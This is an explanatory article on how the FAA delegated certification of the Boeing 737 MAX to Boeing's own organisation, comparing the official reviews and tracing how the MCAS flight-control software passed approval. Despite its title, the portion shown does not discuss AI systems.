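# Did delegated aircraft certification fail as a system, or only in Boeing's hands? The 737 MAX reviews and their lesson for AI self-assessment

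## What is delegated aircraft certification?

Under delegated aircraft certification, a government regulator authorises private people or companies to do part of its work of approving aircraft. In the United States, the people authorised by the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), often work for the manufacturer whose aircraft they judge. The practice is older than the FAA, but it drew worldwide attention after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing employees acting for the FAA had made many of the decisions behind the design's approval. The official reviews disagreed about whether the failure lay in the principle of delegation, the American rules and staffing for it, the FAA's oversight of this aircraft, or Boeing's conduct.

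### Certificates for designs and for single aircraft

US law separates the approval of a design from the approval of each aircraft built to it. A type certificate covers the design. Under the U.S. Code, the FAA issues one when it finds that an aircraft is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly and meets the agency's safety regulations. A production certificate then covers the manufacturer's ability to reproduce that design. Finally, an airworthiness certificate covers one aircraft, identified by serial number, and confirms that it matches the approved design and is in condition for safe operation. A bolt missing from one fuselage is a failure at the airworthiness stage, while a design fault, like the one behind the 737 MAX crashes, goes into every aircraft that the factory builds correctly.

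Approving an aircraft design usually takes five to eight years, according to the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020). The US transportation secretary set up the committee, a panel of five aviation experts, after the 737 MAX crashes to review the FAA's certification process. The manufacturer first briefs the FAA on the proposed design and applies for approval. The FAA then sets the certification basis, which is the list of regulations the design has to meet, and the manufacturer submits plans for the analyses, inspections and tests that will show it meets them. Inspectors check that the parts under test match the drawings, and someone decides whether the evidence for each regulation is good enough. The FAA runs its own flight tests, and a final board confirms that every item in the plans is complete.

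Some of that evidence is analysis, such as a system safety assessment, in which the manufacturer works out how a system can fail, how severe each failure would be and how likely it is. The answers depend on assumptions, including what pilots will do when something breaks. At the time of the 737 MAX project, no regulation required applicants to tell the FAA their design assumptions, although the Special Committee found that the critical ones came up in practice when the FAA reviewed the applicant's proposed methods.

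A manufacturer that changes an approved design seldom needs a new type certificate. Before the early 1940s, even a different engine required one, under the standards then in force. The FAA later explained that this was not a great burden because the standards changed so slowly. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes requiring a new type certificate* (2000) requires a new certificate only if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate substantially the whole design. For lesser changes, the manufacturer can apply for an amended type certificate, which approves the changed version as a variant of the old one.

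The Changed Product Rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Designation of applicable regulations*, determines which regulations the amended version must meet. The change, and any area of the aircraft it affects, must meet the regulations in force on the date of application. The rule allows an older version of a regulation in three cases: where the FAA finds that the change is not significant, where it finds that the change does not affect the part in question, and where meeting the newest version would add little to safety or be impractical. The FAA struck the words "changed product" from the rule in 2012 because it wanted applicants to evaluate the change and its effects rather than certify the entire product a second time, as it explained in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013).

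The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967 and had amended its certificate 13 times by 2020. That was not unusual, since the certificate for the Airbus A319, A320 and A321 had 43 amendments. Another review, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), came from the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. According to the review, the 737 MAX had to meet some regulations as they stood in 1967, some as they stood when Boeing applied in 2012, and some from the years between, along with a few later ones that Boeing chose to adopt.

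The Special Committee asked a wide range of people in the industry and government whether a new type certificate would have produced a safer aircraft, and reported that every expert said no. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, questions that conclusion. It cites a Boeing engineer who had worked on the aircraft and called the conclusion "utterly incorrect", because the amended certificate had let Boeing leave out modern safety features such as newer crew alerting systems. It also argues that treating the aircraft as a derivative had led its designers to think too narrowly about each new feature. The foreign and American regulators on the Joint Authorities Technical Review gave the House staff some support. They found that the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule, and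 that the rule worked for discrete changes but dealt poorly with how changes add up and interact. Even the Special Committee wanted more attention to the combined effect of many changes, which is somewhat at odds with its experts' unanimous answer.

All of this concerns how much of an aircraft anyone has to examine, whereas delegation concerns who examines it. The same weakness would exist if FAA engineers did every examination themselves.

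### Who finds compliance

The FAA distinguishes between showing compliance and finding it. The applicant always shows compliance, by producing analyses and test results and, at the end, signing a statement certifying that the design meets every applicable requirement. Someone acting for the government must then find compliance, which means formally deciding that a given part of the design meets a given rule. That person may be an FAA engineer, or an employee of the applicant who holds the FAA's authority to review the work of engineers at the same company.

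The FAA decides, plan by plan, whether to delegate the work or keep it for its own staff as a "retained item". It weighs how dangerous a mistake would be, how new the technology is and how far it trusts the company's people and procedures. For the 737 MAX, the Special Committee recorded that the FAA at first retained 58 of the 93 detailed certification plans and 67 of the 129 flight test plans. The FAA delegated more as the project went on and its confidence grew, which the committee regarded as typical of a large project. The FAA makes these decisions early and relies largely on what the applicant has told it about which features are new or risky.

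The FAA always keeps some decisions for itself. Designees, the private people and organisations it authorises, cannot exempt a design from a rule, write special conditions (rules for a novel feature that existing regulations do not cover properly), or accept a design as equally safe when it does not strictly comply with a rule. Nor can they approve unproven technology or departures from FAA policy. The government thus keeps the power to set and relax the rules, but the FAA can delegate most of the work of deciding whether a design satisfies them.

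The legal basis for delegation is 49 USC 44702(d), part of *Issuance of certificates*. It allows the head of the FAA to delegate the examination, testing and inspection needed for a certificate, and the issuing of the certificate itself, to "a qualified private person" or an employee under that person's supervision. The FAA can withdraw a delegation at any time for any reason it thinks appropriate. It can also reopen a designee's decision on its own initiative and reverse it. While the FAA was certifying the 737 MAX, the subsection did not reserve any task for the government. Congress added one restriction in December 2020. For features whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, the FAA must now review the assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates any compliance finding, unless the matter is routine.

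Designees can be individuals or organisations. An individual engineer answers to a named FAA adviser, who monitors and rates the work. For organisations, the FAA has a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), whose rules are in part 183 of the aviation regulations. According to the FAA's *Delegated Organizations*, the company usually performs for itself functions it would otherwise have to ask the FAA to perform.

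The Code of Federal Regulations' *Organization Designation Authorization* (2005) calls the company that receives the authorisation the ODA holder, and the group of two or more people inside it who do the FAA's work the ODA unit. The unit may perform only the functions listed in an FAA-approved procedures manual. Its members cannot issue a certificate until the FAA has made any findings it reserved for itself. The company must give them enough authority to do the job and ensure that neither their other duties nor any "other interference" affects it. Such interference is called undue pressure. The FAA may inspect the company's facilities and records at any time.

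The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005), the notice that created the scheme, describes unit members as "legally distinct from" their employer when they perform a delegated function. But the company chooses them, and the FAA told commenters in the notice that it did not regard them as its own appointees. Boeing and others had objected even to FAA review of the names, arguing that an agency overseeing a system should not vet individuals. The FAA replied that it would keep reviewing a company's choices until the company had shown it could choose well, and that it expected to step back from experienced companies eventually. By 2020, according to the Special Committee, the FAA oversaw the appointment process but did not directly take part in selecting members.

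Critics call this delegation self-certification. The 2005 notice and the Special Committee both rejected the term, and they have a legal case, because the authority belongs to the FAA, the FAA can withdraw it, and unit members must make their decisions on the FAA's behalf. But the regulations cannot settle whether, in practice, members keep that duty separate from their employer's interests when a schedule is slipping. The Special Committee conceded that commercial priorities could conflict with a unit's safety priorities.

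### From medical examiners to Boeing's ODA

The first American designees were doctors, appointed by the Aeronautics Branch of the Department of Commerce in 1927 to examine pilots. A 1938 law opened aircraft certification to private individuals, and the government began to appoint designated engineers, manufacturing inspectors and pilot examiners. In 1956 the FAA's predecessor authorised a manufacturer as an organisation for the first time, under a programme called Delegation Option Authorization. The Special Committee traced the delegation used on the 737 MAX to that year. The link is real but slightly overstated, since the FAA recorded that the 1950s programme was meant for small aeroplanes, engines and propellers. Boeing used individual designees in certain areas on its 707 airliner in the same decade.

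The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 created the FAA and included the power to delegate that is now in section 44702(d). Delegation programmes for repair stations, airlines and inspection firms followed. In 1973 Congress reconsidered the system. Representative Jack Brooks complained that "it appears the regulated are regulating themselves", and wanted exceptionally critical oversight. The FAA's head replied that the agency could not do without the private sector's technical skill. The chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, said that the few problems his agency had seen generally came from how the FAA carried out delegation, not from the concept. Congress left the system unchanged. Nearly half a century later, the reviews of the 737 MAX returned to the same disagreement with far more evidence.

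The 2005 rule replaced the earlier programmes with a single one. It widened the range of tasks that a company could perform and let in organisations that held no FAA certificate of their own. The FAA would now supervise how an organisation ran its unit and spend less time on each person in it. Of the 36 parties that commented, 14 opposed the rule, including United Airlines and two unions, the Professional Airways Systems Specialists and the National Air Traffic Controllers Association. One commenter predicted that supervising systems instead of individuals would make oversight less technical and eventually reduce safety. The FAA disagreed, saying it had found that approvals by delegated organisations were as good as its own. It expected the change to free its staff for more critical work.

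Boeing used organisational delegation for the 777-300ER in the early 2000s, under the older programmes. It moved to an ODA in 2009 and used it on the 787, the 737 MAX and the 777X. One FAA office near Seattle, the Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office, did most of the day-to-day supervision. Its staff audited the ODA unit and worked on the items in Boeing's projects that the FAA had not delegated.

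In the FAA reauthorisation acts of 2012 and 2018, Congress told the agency to expand its use of delegation. The 2018 act also called for progress towards using it fully. That act became law on 5 October 2018, twenty-four days before the first 737 MAX crash.

By 2019 the FAA depended heavily on people it did not employ. The Special Committee counted about 7,500 designees, compared with a staff of about 1,340 in the Aircraft Certification Service, the branch of the FAA that approves designs. Boeing's unit alone was larger than the whole service, with 1,004 members in engineering and 395 in manufacturing. These headcounts exaggerate the imbalance somewhat, because unit members can also have ordinary company duties. But they give an idea of what the FAA would need to do the work itself, and defenders of delegation rely on this point.

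### The crashes and the software

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A diver died during the recovery. On 7 November the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual to give crews a procedure for when the aircraft's tail surface moved on its own, but the 737 MAX kept flying. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in very similar circumstances six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft in the United States three days later. It had issued the design's amended type certificate almost exactly two years earlier.

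Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a new function in the flight control computer's software. The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, in a different position, and its nose tended to pitch up in some conditions. MCAS was meant to counter this. If the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at an abnormally steep angle, close to a stall, the software moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down. The House Committee reported that a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS and that it could activate repeatedly. On both flights it did so while the pilots struggled to bring the nose back up. During development, the software had changed from what the chair of the Joint Authorities Technical Review called "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive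 system". Boeing's list of 12 significant changes to the aircraft had no separate entry for MCAS, which came under number 11, "system revisions".

Delegation came into question because the FAA had handed approval of the flight control system, including MCAS, to Boeing's unit after several years of reserving that approval for its own staff. Boeing and the FAA both maintained afterwards that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House staff argued that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed. That may be true, but it does not by itself show that delegation was at fault, because if the design complied, an FAA engineer applying the same rules to the same evidence should have approved it too.

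## What did each review examine and conclude?

Four official bodies produced the five main reviews of the 737 MAX's certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review published its findings in October 2019, the Special Committee in January 2020 and the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure in September 2020. The Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, has its own watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG). The OIG issued a timeline of events in June 2020 (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020) and a full assessment in February 2021. The reviews' conclusions about delegation range from endorsement to near condemnation, but the reviewers had different instructions and saw different evidence.

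| Review | Who did it, and for whom | Evidence | Outside its scope | Verdict on delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Authorities Technical Review, October 2019 | An independent chair and 28 members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, for the FAA's head of aviation safety | Briefings from the FAA and Boeing; two weeks with compliance documents held by Boeing | Systems unrelated to the flight controls; the decision to let the aircraft fly again | None on whether ODA is desirable; its bureaucracy may stifle communication |
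| Special Committee, January 2020 | Five aviation experts, for the transportation secretary | Six months of briefings, interviews and site visits | Finding fault; investigating the accidents; technical evaluation of the aircraft | "Appropriate and effective"; the FAA should keep it and deal with undue pressure |
| Department of Transportation OIG, June 2020 | Government auditors, for the secretary and members of Congress | A chronology from January 2012 to the second crash | Recommendations | None |
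| House Committee majority staff, September 2020 | Democratic staff, for the committee's chair and its aviation subcommittee's chair | About 600,000 pages of records, two dozen official interviews, five hearings, whistleblowers | No comparable limits | Excessive delegation eroded FAA oversight, and the structure creates conflicts of interest |
| Department of Transportation OIG, February 2021 | Government auditors, after the same requests | An audit of how the FAA certified the 737 MAX 8 and oversaw Boeing's ODA | Other companies' ODAs | Boeing's ODA does not ensure that unit members are independent enough |

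### What the reviewers could see

Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, and his part of the agency had certified the aircraft. The review had some safeguards, since its chair, Christopher Hart, was a former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board and none of its FAA members had worked on the 737 MAX certification. The foreign members came from Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The team met in person for four weeks in total between about May and September 2019.

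Bahrami asked for recommendations whether or not the members agreed on them, so a given recommendation may have had the support of the whole team or only part of it. Hart wrote in his covering letter that the recommendations did not address "the desirability of the ODA concept in general". He did raise the wider problem that, as aircraft systems grow more complex, a design can comply with every regulation and still be unsafe. The team's findings on the flight controls deserve weight because its members had read the compliance documents themselves, but its silence on the merits of delegation is not evidence for either side.

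Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao created the Special Committee in April 2019. Captain Lee Moak and Darren McDew, a retired Air Force general, chaired it, and the other members were Gretchen Haskins, Kenneth Hylander and David Grizzle. They called their approach "collaborative, not investigatory" and thought it encouraged people to speak freely. They heard from five trade associations, six unions and employee associations, four government bodies and six companies, five of which make aircraft or engines. Two of the unions had opposed the ODA rule in 2005, so the committee heard from critics of delegation as well as supporters.

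The committee's instructions were a more serious limitation. Chao had asked for a review of the process, which excluded a technical evaluation of the aircraft or the assumptions behind its safety assessments. One of those assumptions, about how pilots would respond when MCAS misfired, was central to both crashes. So the committee could find, without testing the information that went into the process, that the FAA and Boeing had followed it. The committee conceded that, in hindsight, several assumptions about pilots' performance and training might no longer hold.

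The committee also put its findings in the context of the American safety record, in which deaths on air carriers had fallen from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in the 1996 fiscal year to 0.6 in the 2019 fiscal year. Both 737 MAX crashes happened in the 2019 fiscal year. With roughly a billion passengers a year, a rate of 0.6 means about six deaths, so the figure must leave out the 346 people who died on two foreign airlines. It is good evidence that flying in the United States is safe, but little evidence of how safe American-designed aircraft are elsewhere.

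When the committee published its findings, HeraldNet reported its view that delegation makes flying safer provided that there is "proper oversight" and that safety management systems are in place. A safety management system is a company-wide procedure for finding and reducing hazards before they cause harm. The committee noted that the FAA required airlines to have one, but not the companies that design and build aircraft. Some manufacturers had adopted such systems voluntarily, but they were not required to have them when the FAA certified the 737 MAX.

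The House investigation had much greater reach. It began within days of the second crash and lasted 18 months. The committee could issue subpoenas, and its staff sent 23 oversight letters, 12 of which requested records. They received material from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others, and conducted transcribed interviews with people including the 737 MAX programme's former general manager, its former chief engineer and Bahrami. CBS News called the committee's report the most thorough to date and noted that the committee's Republican staff had taken no part in it.

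The House staff organised their findings around five themes:

- production pressure at Boeing
- Boeing's faulty assumptions about the design and about pilots
- Boeing's concealment of information
- conflicts of interest among unit members
- Boeing's influence over FAA managers

Three of the five concern the company, although the staff concluded that the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed". They complained that there was too much delegation, which implies that less might be acceptable.

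Nine days after the second crash, Chao made a narrower request of the inspector general, asking for an objective history of the certification. Several members of Congress also asked about the FAA's reliance on the ODA programme. The June 2020 timeline answered Chao's request and made no recommendations. In the February 2021 audit, the inspector general agreed with the Special Committee that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But the auditors also found that weaknesses in the FAA's guidance and processes had led to "a significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, and that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash.

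By then the FAA had begun its own reforms. According to *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021), the auditors still concluded that "much work remains". They made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted all of them. The inspector general's office lists two as open, neither of which is about delegation. One would update the Changed Product Rule, and the other would formalise the work of the FAA group that evaluates pilot training and operations.

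In December 2020 the Republican majority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported that FAA managers often sided with airlines against the agency's own inspectors. The staff drew on 57 whistleblowers, about 13,000 pages of documents and interviews with ten FAA employees, but did not focus on the certification of the 737 MAX. They also reported that senior FAA leaders might have obstructed the inspector general's review of the crashes. If so, the inspector general's reports are more likely to understate than exaggerate the agency's failings.

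### The Republican response to the House report

Peter DeFazio, the Democrat who chaired the House committee, thought it made matters worse that the 737 MAX had been found compliant. "The problem is it was compliant and not safe", he said, according to Fortune (2020). The committee's senior Republican, Sam Graves, and his counterpart on the aviation subcommittee, Garret Graves, objected that legislation should be based on expert recommendations, "not a partisan investigative report". They also argued, Rappler reported, that none of the other reviews had reached the House staff's conclusion about the certification system.

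They were broadly right about the other reviews, but their argument proves less than it seems to, because no other body at the time had both the mandate and the documents to reach the House staff's conclusion. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had not assessed the merits of the ODA concept, the Special Committee had been told not to find fault, and the inspector general had published only a timeline.

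Sam Graves had relied on the Special Committee from the start. In January 2020, he said its report "clearly dispels the narrative" of a broken system that must be completely rebuilt, according to AJOT, a transport trade publication. When the inspector general's timeline came out in June, Sam and Garret Graves told AJOT they looked forward to that office's recommendations to inform Congress. The recommendations came two months after Congress had legislated. On the independence of unit members, they supported the House staff more than the Special Committee, which had called the delegation system "well controlled".

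The two parties agreed more about remedies than about what had gone wrong. Twelve days after the House report came out, both Republicans joined DeFazio and Rick Larsen, the subcommittee's chair, in announcing a reform bill (*T&I Leaders Unveil Bipartisan Legislation to Strengthen FAA's Certification Process*, 2020). In November, Sam Graves praised the bill for following the experts' conclusion that the system "should be improved but not dismantled" (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020). The law Congress passed in December kept delegation but restricted it.

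### Four levels of failure

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "system". "The system failed" can mean any of four things, and each calls for a different remedy.

**The principle of delegation.** A manufacturer's employees cannot reliably judge its designs on the government's behalf, whatever the safeguards. Government staff should do the work instead.

Delegation can work, but not with the rules, staffing and structure that the United States gave it. The remedy is to redesign that arrangement, for example by changing who appoints unit members or how many engineers the FAA employs to supervise them.

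FAA officials had adequate powers to oversee delegated certification but used them badly on the 737 MAX. The remedy is better supervision under much the same rules.

**Boeing's conduct.** The rules and supervision would have been good enough for a candid and careful applicant, but Boeing was not one. The remedy is to punish or reform the company, and perhaps withdraw its delegated authority.

More than one of these can be true. The House staff blamed the last three to varying degrees. The Special Committee defended the first two and found that the FAA had acted appropriately in deciding how closely to involve itself, and that it and Boeing had tried in good faith to comply.

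The distinction between the idea of delegation and its execution dates back at least to the 1973 congressional review, when the chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board blamed the execution. He had little evidence by his own account, which the Special Committee recorded: the cases were so isolated that, with one exception, it was hard to generalise from them. His distinction is also too coarse for the 737 MAX, because a badly written rule, an inattentive official and a deceitful company would all count as poor execution. Someone could therefore fully accept his verdict and still believe that the American arrangement needs rebuilding.

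### Evidence that would separate the levels

Whether Boeing and the FAA followed the rules is only partial evidence of whether delegation failed as a system. A clear breach would suggest a failure of conduct or oversight, while a dangerous aircraft despite full compliance would suggest a fault in the rules. But a company can follow a procedure exactly while supplying bad information, and the FAA can follow the rules while choosing poorly what to delegate. Even a fault in the rules would not count against delegation if it lay in a safety standard, such as one about how fast pilots react. Compliance was also less clear than the Special Committee's summary implies. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that some available regulations, policies and methods for dealing with human factors and the interaction of systems were applied to the 737 MAX only in part or not at all.

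Another test is to imagine an honest firm in Boeing's place, with the same design, deadlines and mistaken beliefs about pilots, but willing to tell the FAA everything it knew. Boeing's lack of candour made the difference if the FAA would then have caught the problem. If the software would have passed anyway, the failure had a more basic cause. But governments regulate safety partly to protect the public from careless or dishonest firms, so an arrangement that works only when the applicant is candid has a weakness of its own. Proof that Boeing misled the FAA would therefore not show that the arrangement was sound.

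If several American manufacturers had the same weakness, that would suggest a fault in the US arrangement. If it also appeared in countries with different rules, delegation itself would be in doubt, and the Special Committee noted that Canada and the European Union both use a form of delegation. A fault found only at Boeing is harder to interpret, because a dedicated FAA office oversaw the company, and a bad company and a bad overseer would leave much the same pattern of failures. Telling them apart requires internal records of what each side knew and when, so the House staff's documents matter even to readers who distrust the staff's conclusions.

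The most direct test of delegation is to compare it with work that government staff do themselves. If FAA engineers make fewer mistakes on comparable tasks, the case against delegation is strong, but if they miss the same things, moving the work back to the government would achieve little. Simply counting errors would mislead, because the FAA tends to keep the riskiest and newest items, where even excellent engineers will make more mistakes. The 737 MAX alone cannot settle the question, because FAA staff kept approval of its flight controls for several years before delegating it, so both methods had a chance to catch the fault. A fair comparison would also need a government agency with enough engineers for the job, and the FAA did not have enough in 2017.

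## How did the faulty flight-control software pass certification?

By the time the FAA delegated approval of MCAS to Boeing's unit, Boeing had already made the software considerably more powerful, but the FAA engineers responsible for it still had the original version in mind. The Department of Transportation OIG's June 2020 timeline sets out the order of events, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review helps explain why Boeing's compliance documents gave so little warning.

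### A modest addition, 2012–2015

Boeing applied for the amended type certificate in January 2012. (The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives 30 June, but the inspector general and the Special Committee say January, and the committee records that the regulations in force on 27 January applied.) Boeing introduced FAA staff to the design that spring, and a master certification plan was in place by November 2013. In February 2014, Boeing and the FAA settled which regulations the aircraft had to meet, with adjustments until 2015.

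In early meetings with the FAA, Boeing presented MCAS "briefly with limited details", according to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. Boeing described the software as a modification of the speed trim system, which already adjusted the stabiliser automatically on older 737s. Minutes of a June 2013 company meeting show that Boeing officials chose this description so that the FAA would not ask for more pilot training. Boeing also indicated that MCAS would seldom activate, so the FAA did not review it in detail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020).

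The inspector general said MCAS was "not an area of emphasis" (Global News, 2020). FAA staff concentrated on parts of the aircraft they thought riskier, such as the larger engines and the landing gear (The Nation Thailand, *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*).

Boeing's description had some basis. The flight control system it was adapting had a safe record over 200 million flight hours, and a version of MCAS already flew on the military tanker based on the 767, which was partly why Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS new. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the FAA should still have treated it as new, because the 737 MAX version differed from the tanker's in important ways.

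Boeing was also using the stabiliser for an unfamiliar purpose. Aircraft normally use it for trim, which holds the nose at a steady angle so that the pilot does not have to keep pushing or pulling the control column. MCAS moved it to change how heavy the column felt, a use the regulations had not anticipated. The review team believed that FAA engineers who understood this use would probably have demanded an issue paper, a document in which the FAA and an applicant settle how to handle something the rules do not cover.

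How closely the FAA examined MCAS depended on how Boeing chose to describe it. According to Gates, the inspector general later found that the FAA did not focus on MCAS because Boeing had not identified it as a significant change.

### What the Changed Product Rule left out

FAA officials never doubted that the 737 MAX qualified as a variant of the older 737. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA's guidance on when a change is big enough to need a new certificate focused on large structural changes. Under that guidance, new software or a new role for the crew did not count as a substantial change.

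The Changed Product Rule covers changes and the areas they affect, and Boeing presented its changes one at a time. MCAS was a change, while the angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air, were the same as on the previous 737. Adding MCAS did not alter the sensors, so they counted as unaffected. But MCAS depended on them, and a false reading could now move the aircraft's tail. Members of the review team recommended that the FAA also examine "areas affecting a change", which would have included the sensors.

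Boeing carried over assumptions from earlier 737s about how crews would cope with a false angle-of-attack reading, without formally checking them. The review team found that MCAS had made those assumptions invalid in some conditions. A bad sensor already produced several distracting effects in the cockpit. With MCAS, the crew also had to notice that the stabiliser was moving, and Boeing's analysis did not adequately consider whether the other effects would keep them from noticing the movement.

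One regulation, 14 CFR 25.1302, might have exposed the problem. It requires that a trained crew be able to use the cockpit equipment, each piece alone and in combination with the rest. The regulation was only partly applied to the 737 MAX. Boeing did not identify MCAS as something that needed to comply, and nobody designed human-factors tests for it. The official data sheet still implies that the whole aircraft complied, because it lists exceptions to about 40 regulations but none to this one.

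Boeing justified its exceptions to the newest regulations, including the one on crew alerts, partly by arguing that differences from the previous 737 might confuse pilots. It assumed that 737 MAX pilots would have flown the older model. That was wrong for airlines such as Air Canada, which had never bought a 737 before, and for the first officer of the Ethiopian Airlines flight, who had gone straight to the 737 MAX.

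The FAA officials the team interviewed disagreed about how to apply the Changed Product Rule, and some complained that the guidance was vague. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the Department of Transportation OIG's February 2021 audit, also found that the guidance did not adequately address adding new technology to existing models.

### The move to low speed, 2016

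Boeing began its flight tests in January 2016 with a version of MCAS meant for high speeds, mainly for wind-up turns, which the pilot keeps tightening. Without MCAS, the aircraft risked failing the handling requirements in such manoeuvres.

The tests then showed that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed with only the speed trim system helping, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover this. Air pushes less hard on the tail at low speed, so the software had to move the stabiliser further to get the same effect. The extension also meant that MCAS, which was designed for an unusual manoeuvre, could now act in much more ordinary "1g" flight, when the aircraft is not turning or pulling up hard.

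Boeing's engineers made the change in revision D of the software requirements by adding low-speed values to a table. Revision C had only high-speed values, like the tanker's. The FAA certified the aircraft with revision E, but Boeing never updated the system safety assessment beyond revision C, because it regarded high speed as the critical case and concluded that the low-speed values did not need a new assessment. The certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment did not describe the extension either.

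The reviews disagree about what Boeing did internally. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team saw no documented analysis of risks or failures after revision C. The inspector general found that Boeing revised its hazard assessment in 2016, after making MCAS more powerful, but did not submit the revision to the FAA. The accounts most likely differ because the technical review team never saw the revised assessment.

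Even an up-to-date description of MCAS would have been hard to follow, because many of the certification documents were revised versions of papers for the previous 737 and the details were scattered across several of them. Nobody had produced a safety assessment of MCAS as a complete function. Important assumptions were in Boeing's internal "coordination sheets", while the FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment. The summary arrived when the FAA was about to authorise the official flight tests. The team considered this much too late for the agency to influence the design.

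Some FAA staff had been briefed on MCAS, but the team could not find out exactly what they had heard. It concluded that FAA engineers could not have learned from the documents alone how MCAS was built, which signals it used or how far it could move the stabiliser.

The FAA also failed to share information internally. By 2016, its test pilots knew that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful, but the news never reached the engineers responsible for assessing the system's safety. Boeing should have sent those engineers the documents, but the FAA already had the most important fact about the new version.

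### Four seconds

Boeing treated an MCAS malfunction as a milder form of a known emergency called runaway stabiliser, in which the stabiliser moves without the pilot's command. Pilots are trained to correct the movement with the electric trim and then switch off the motor that drives the stabiliser.

FAA guidance for flight tests often allows one second for a pilot to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. Boeing used the total as a design assumption. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so before the pilot responded it would move

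0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees.

Boeing thought that a pilot could easily overcome a movement of about one degree. According to The Columbian, Boeing's revised hazard assessment also found that taking more than 10 seconds to respond would be catastrophic because the pilot could not regain control. At the same rate, the movement would reach 2.7 degrees in 10 seconds, unless MCAS reached its limit first. By Boeing's own analysis, a pilot who responded more than about six seconds later than expected would lose the aircraft.

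Very little evidence supported the four-second assumption. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the FAA's guidance. The three-second reaction time went back at least to a 1968 document, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Test pilots also know which failure is coming. In FAA experiments, some private pilots took many seconds, or even minutes, to recognise and deal with a malfunction. A NASA study found that working airline pilots were substantially slower than the guidance assumed, even when they expected the event. Boeing did not have to justify its figure, because manufacturers had to do so only if they assumed a recognition time of less than one second.

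The calculation also covers only one activation. MCAS could activate again after the pilot had corrected it, but Boeing concluded that several activations were no worse than one because it assumed the crew would fully restore the trim each time. If they restored it only partly, the remaining error would grow with each activation. The aircraft would then be harder to recover by hand, since the force needed to turn the manual trim wheel increases with speed and with the size of the error. Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce those forces.

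A related flight requirement was even more lenient. To show that the aircraft was controllable when out of trim, Boeing used three seconds of stabilizer movement at 0.2 degrees per second, or 0.6 degrees. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, which would have given 0.81 degrees in three seconds, about a third more.

### One in 10 million

The more serious a failure, the less likely it has to be. Boeing's safety assessment rated one kind of MCAS failure as "hazardous", so it had to show a probability of no more than one in 10 million. It did this by multiplying the chance that the system would fail by the chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight envelope, the range of speeds and manoeuvres in which it can fly. Boeing put the second figure at one in 1,000. The requirement then becomes

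*P*(system failure) × 10⁻³ ≤ 10⁻⁷, so *P*(system failure) ≤ 10⁻⁴.

MCAS itself could therefore meet this requirement with a failure probability of one in 10,000, a thousand times the headline figure.

The one-in-1,000 figure came from FAA flight-test guidance. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the FAA had meant it for choosing which conditions to test when judging how an aircraft handles, and using it in a safety calculation was not standard industry practice. Multiplying by it also makes sense only if the failure is not hazardous outside that part of the flight envelope, but on both fatal flights MCAS activated wrongly during an ordinary climb after take-off.

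Boeing had combined parts of several guidance documents in its safety work, and the team found no formal record of which parts it had used. The team thought the FAA should have insisted on a written agreement. An FAA engineer could have challenged this from papers the agency had, unlike the hazard assessment, which Boeing kept to itself.

In a separate analysis of failures involving several systems, Boeing considered the case where one angle-of-attack sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading, and rated the result as catastrophic. Because that was already the worst rating, Boeing did not update the analysis when it added MCAS, and it never examined a false reading from one sensor alone. European regulators had recommended that Boeing submit the analysis as part of the certification, but Boeing kept it as an internal document. This is apparently the analysis the inspector general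 described, in which Boeing accepted the danger of a sensor failure because it judged the chance extremely remote.

### How the approval passed to Boeing

The FAA handed over most of the certification plans between late 2013 and late 2016.

| Stage | Plans in total | Kept by the FAA | Delegated to Boeing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First decision | 93 | 58 (62%) | 35 (38%) | Special Committee |
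| Late 2013 | 87 | 59 (68%) | 28 (32%) | The Columbian |
| Late 2016 | 91 | 12 (13%) | 79 (87%) | The Columbian |
| March 2017 | 91 | 0 | 91 (100%) | The Columbian |

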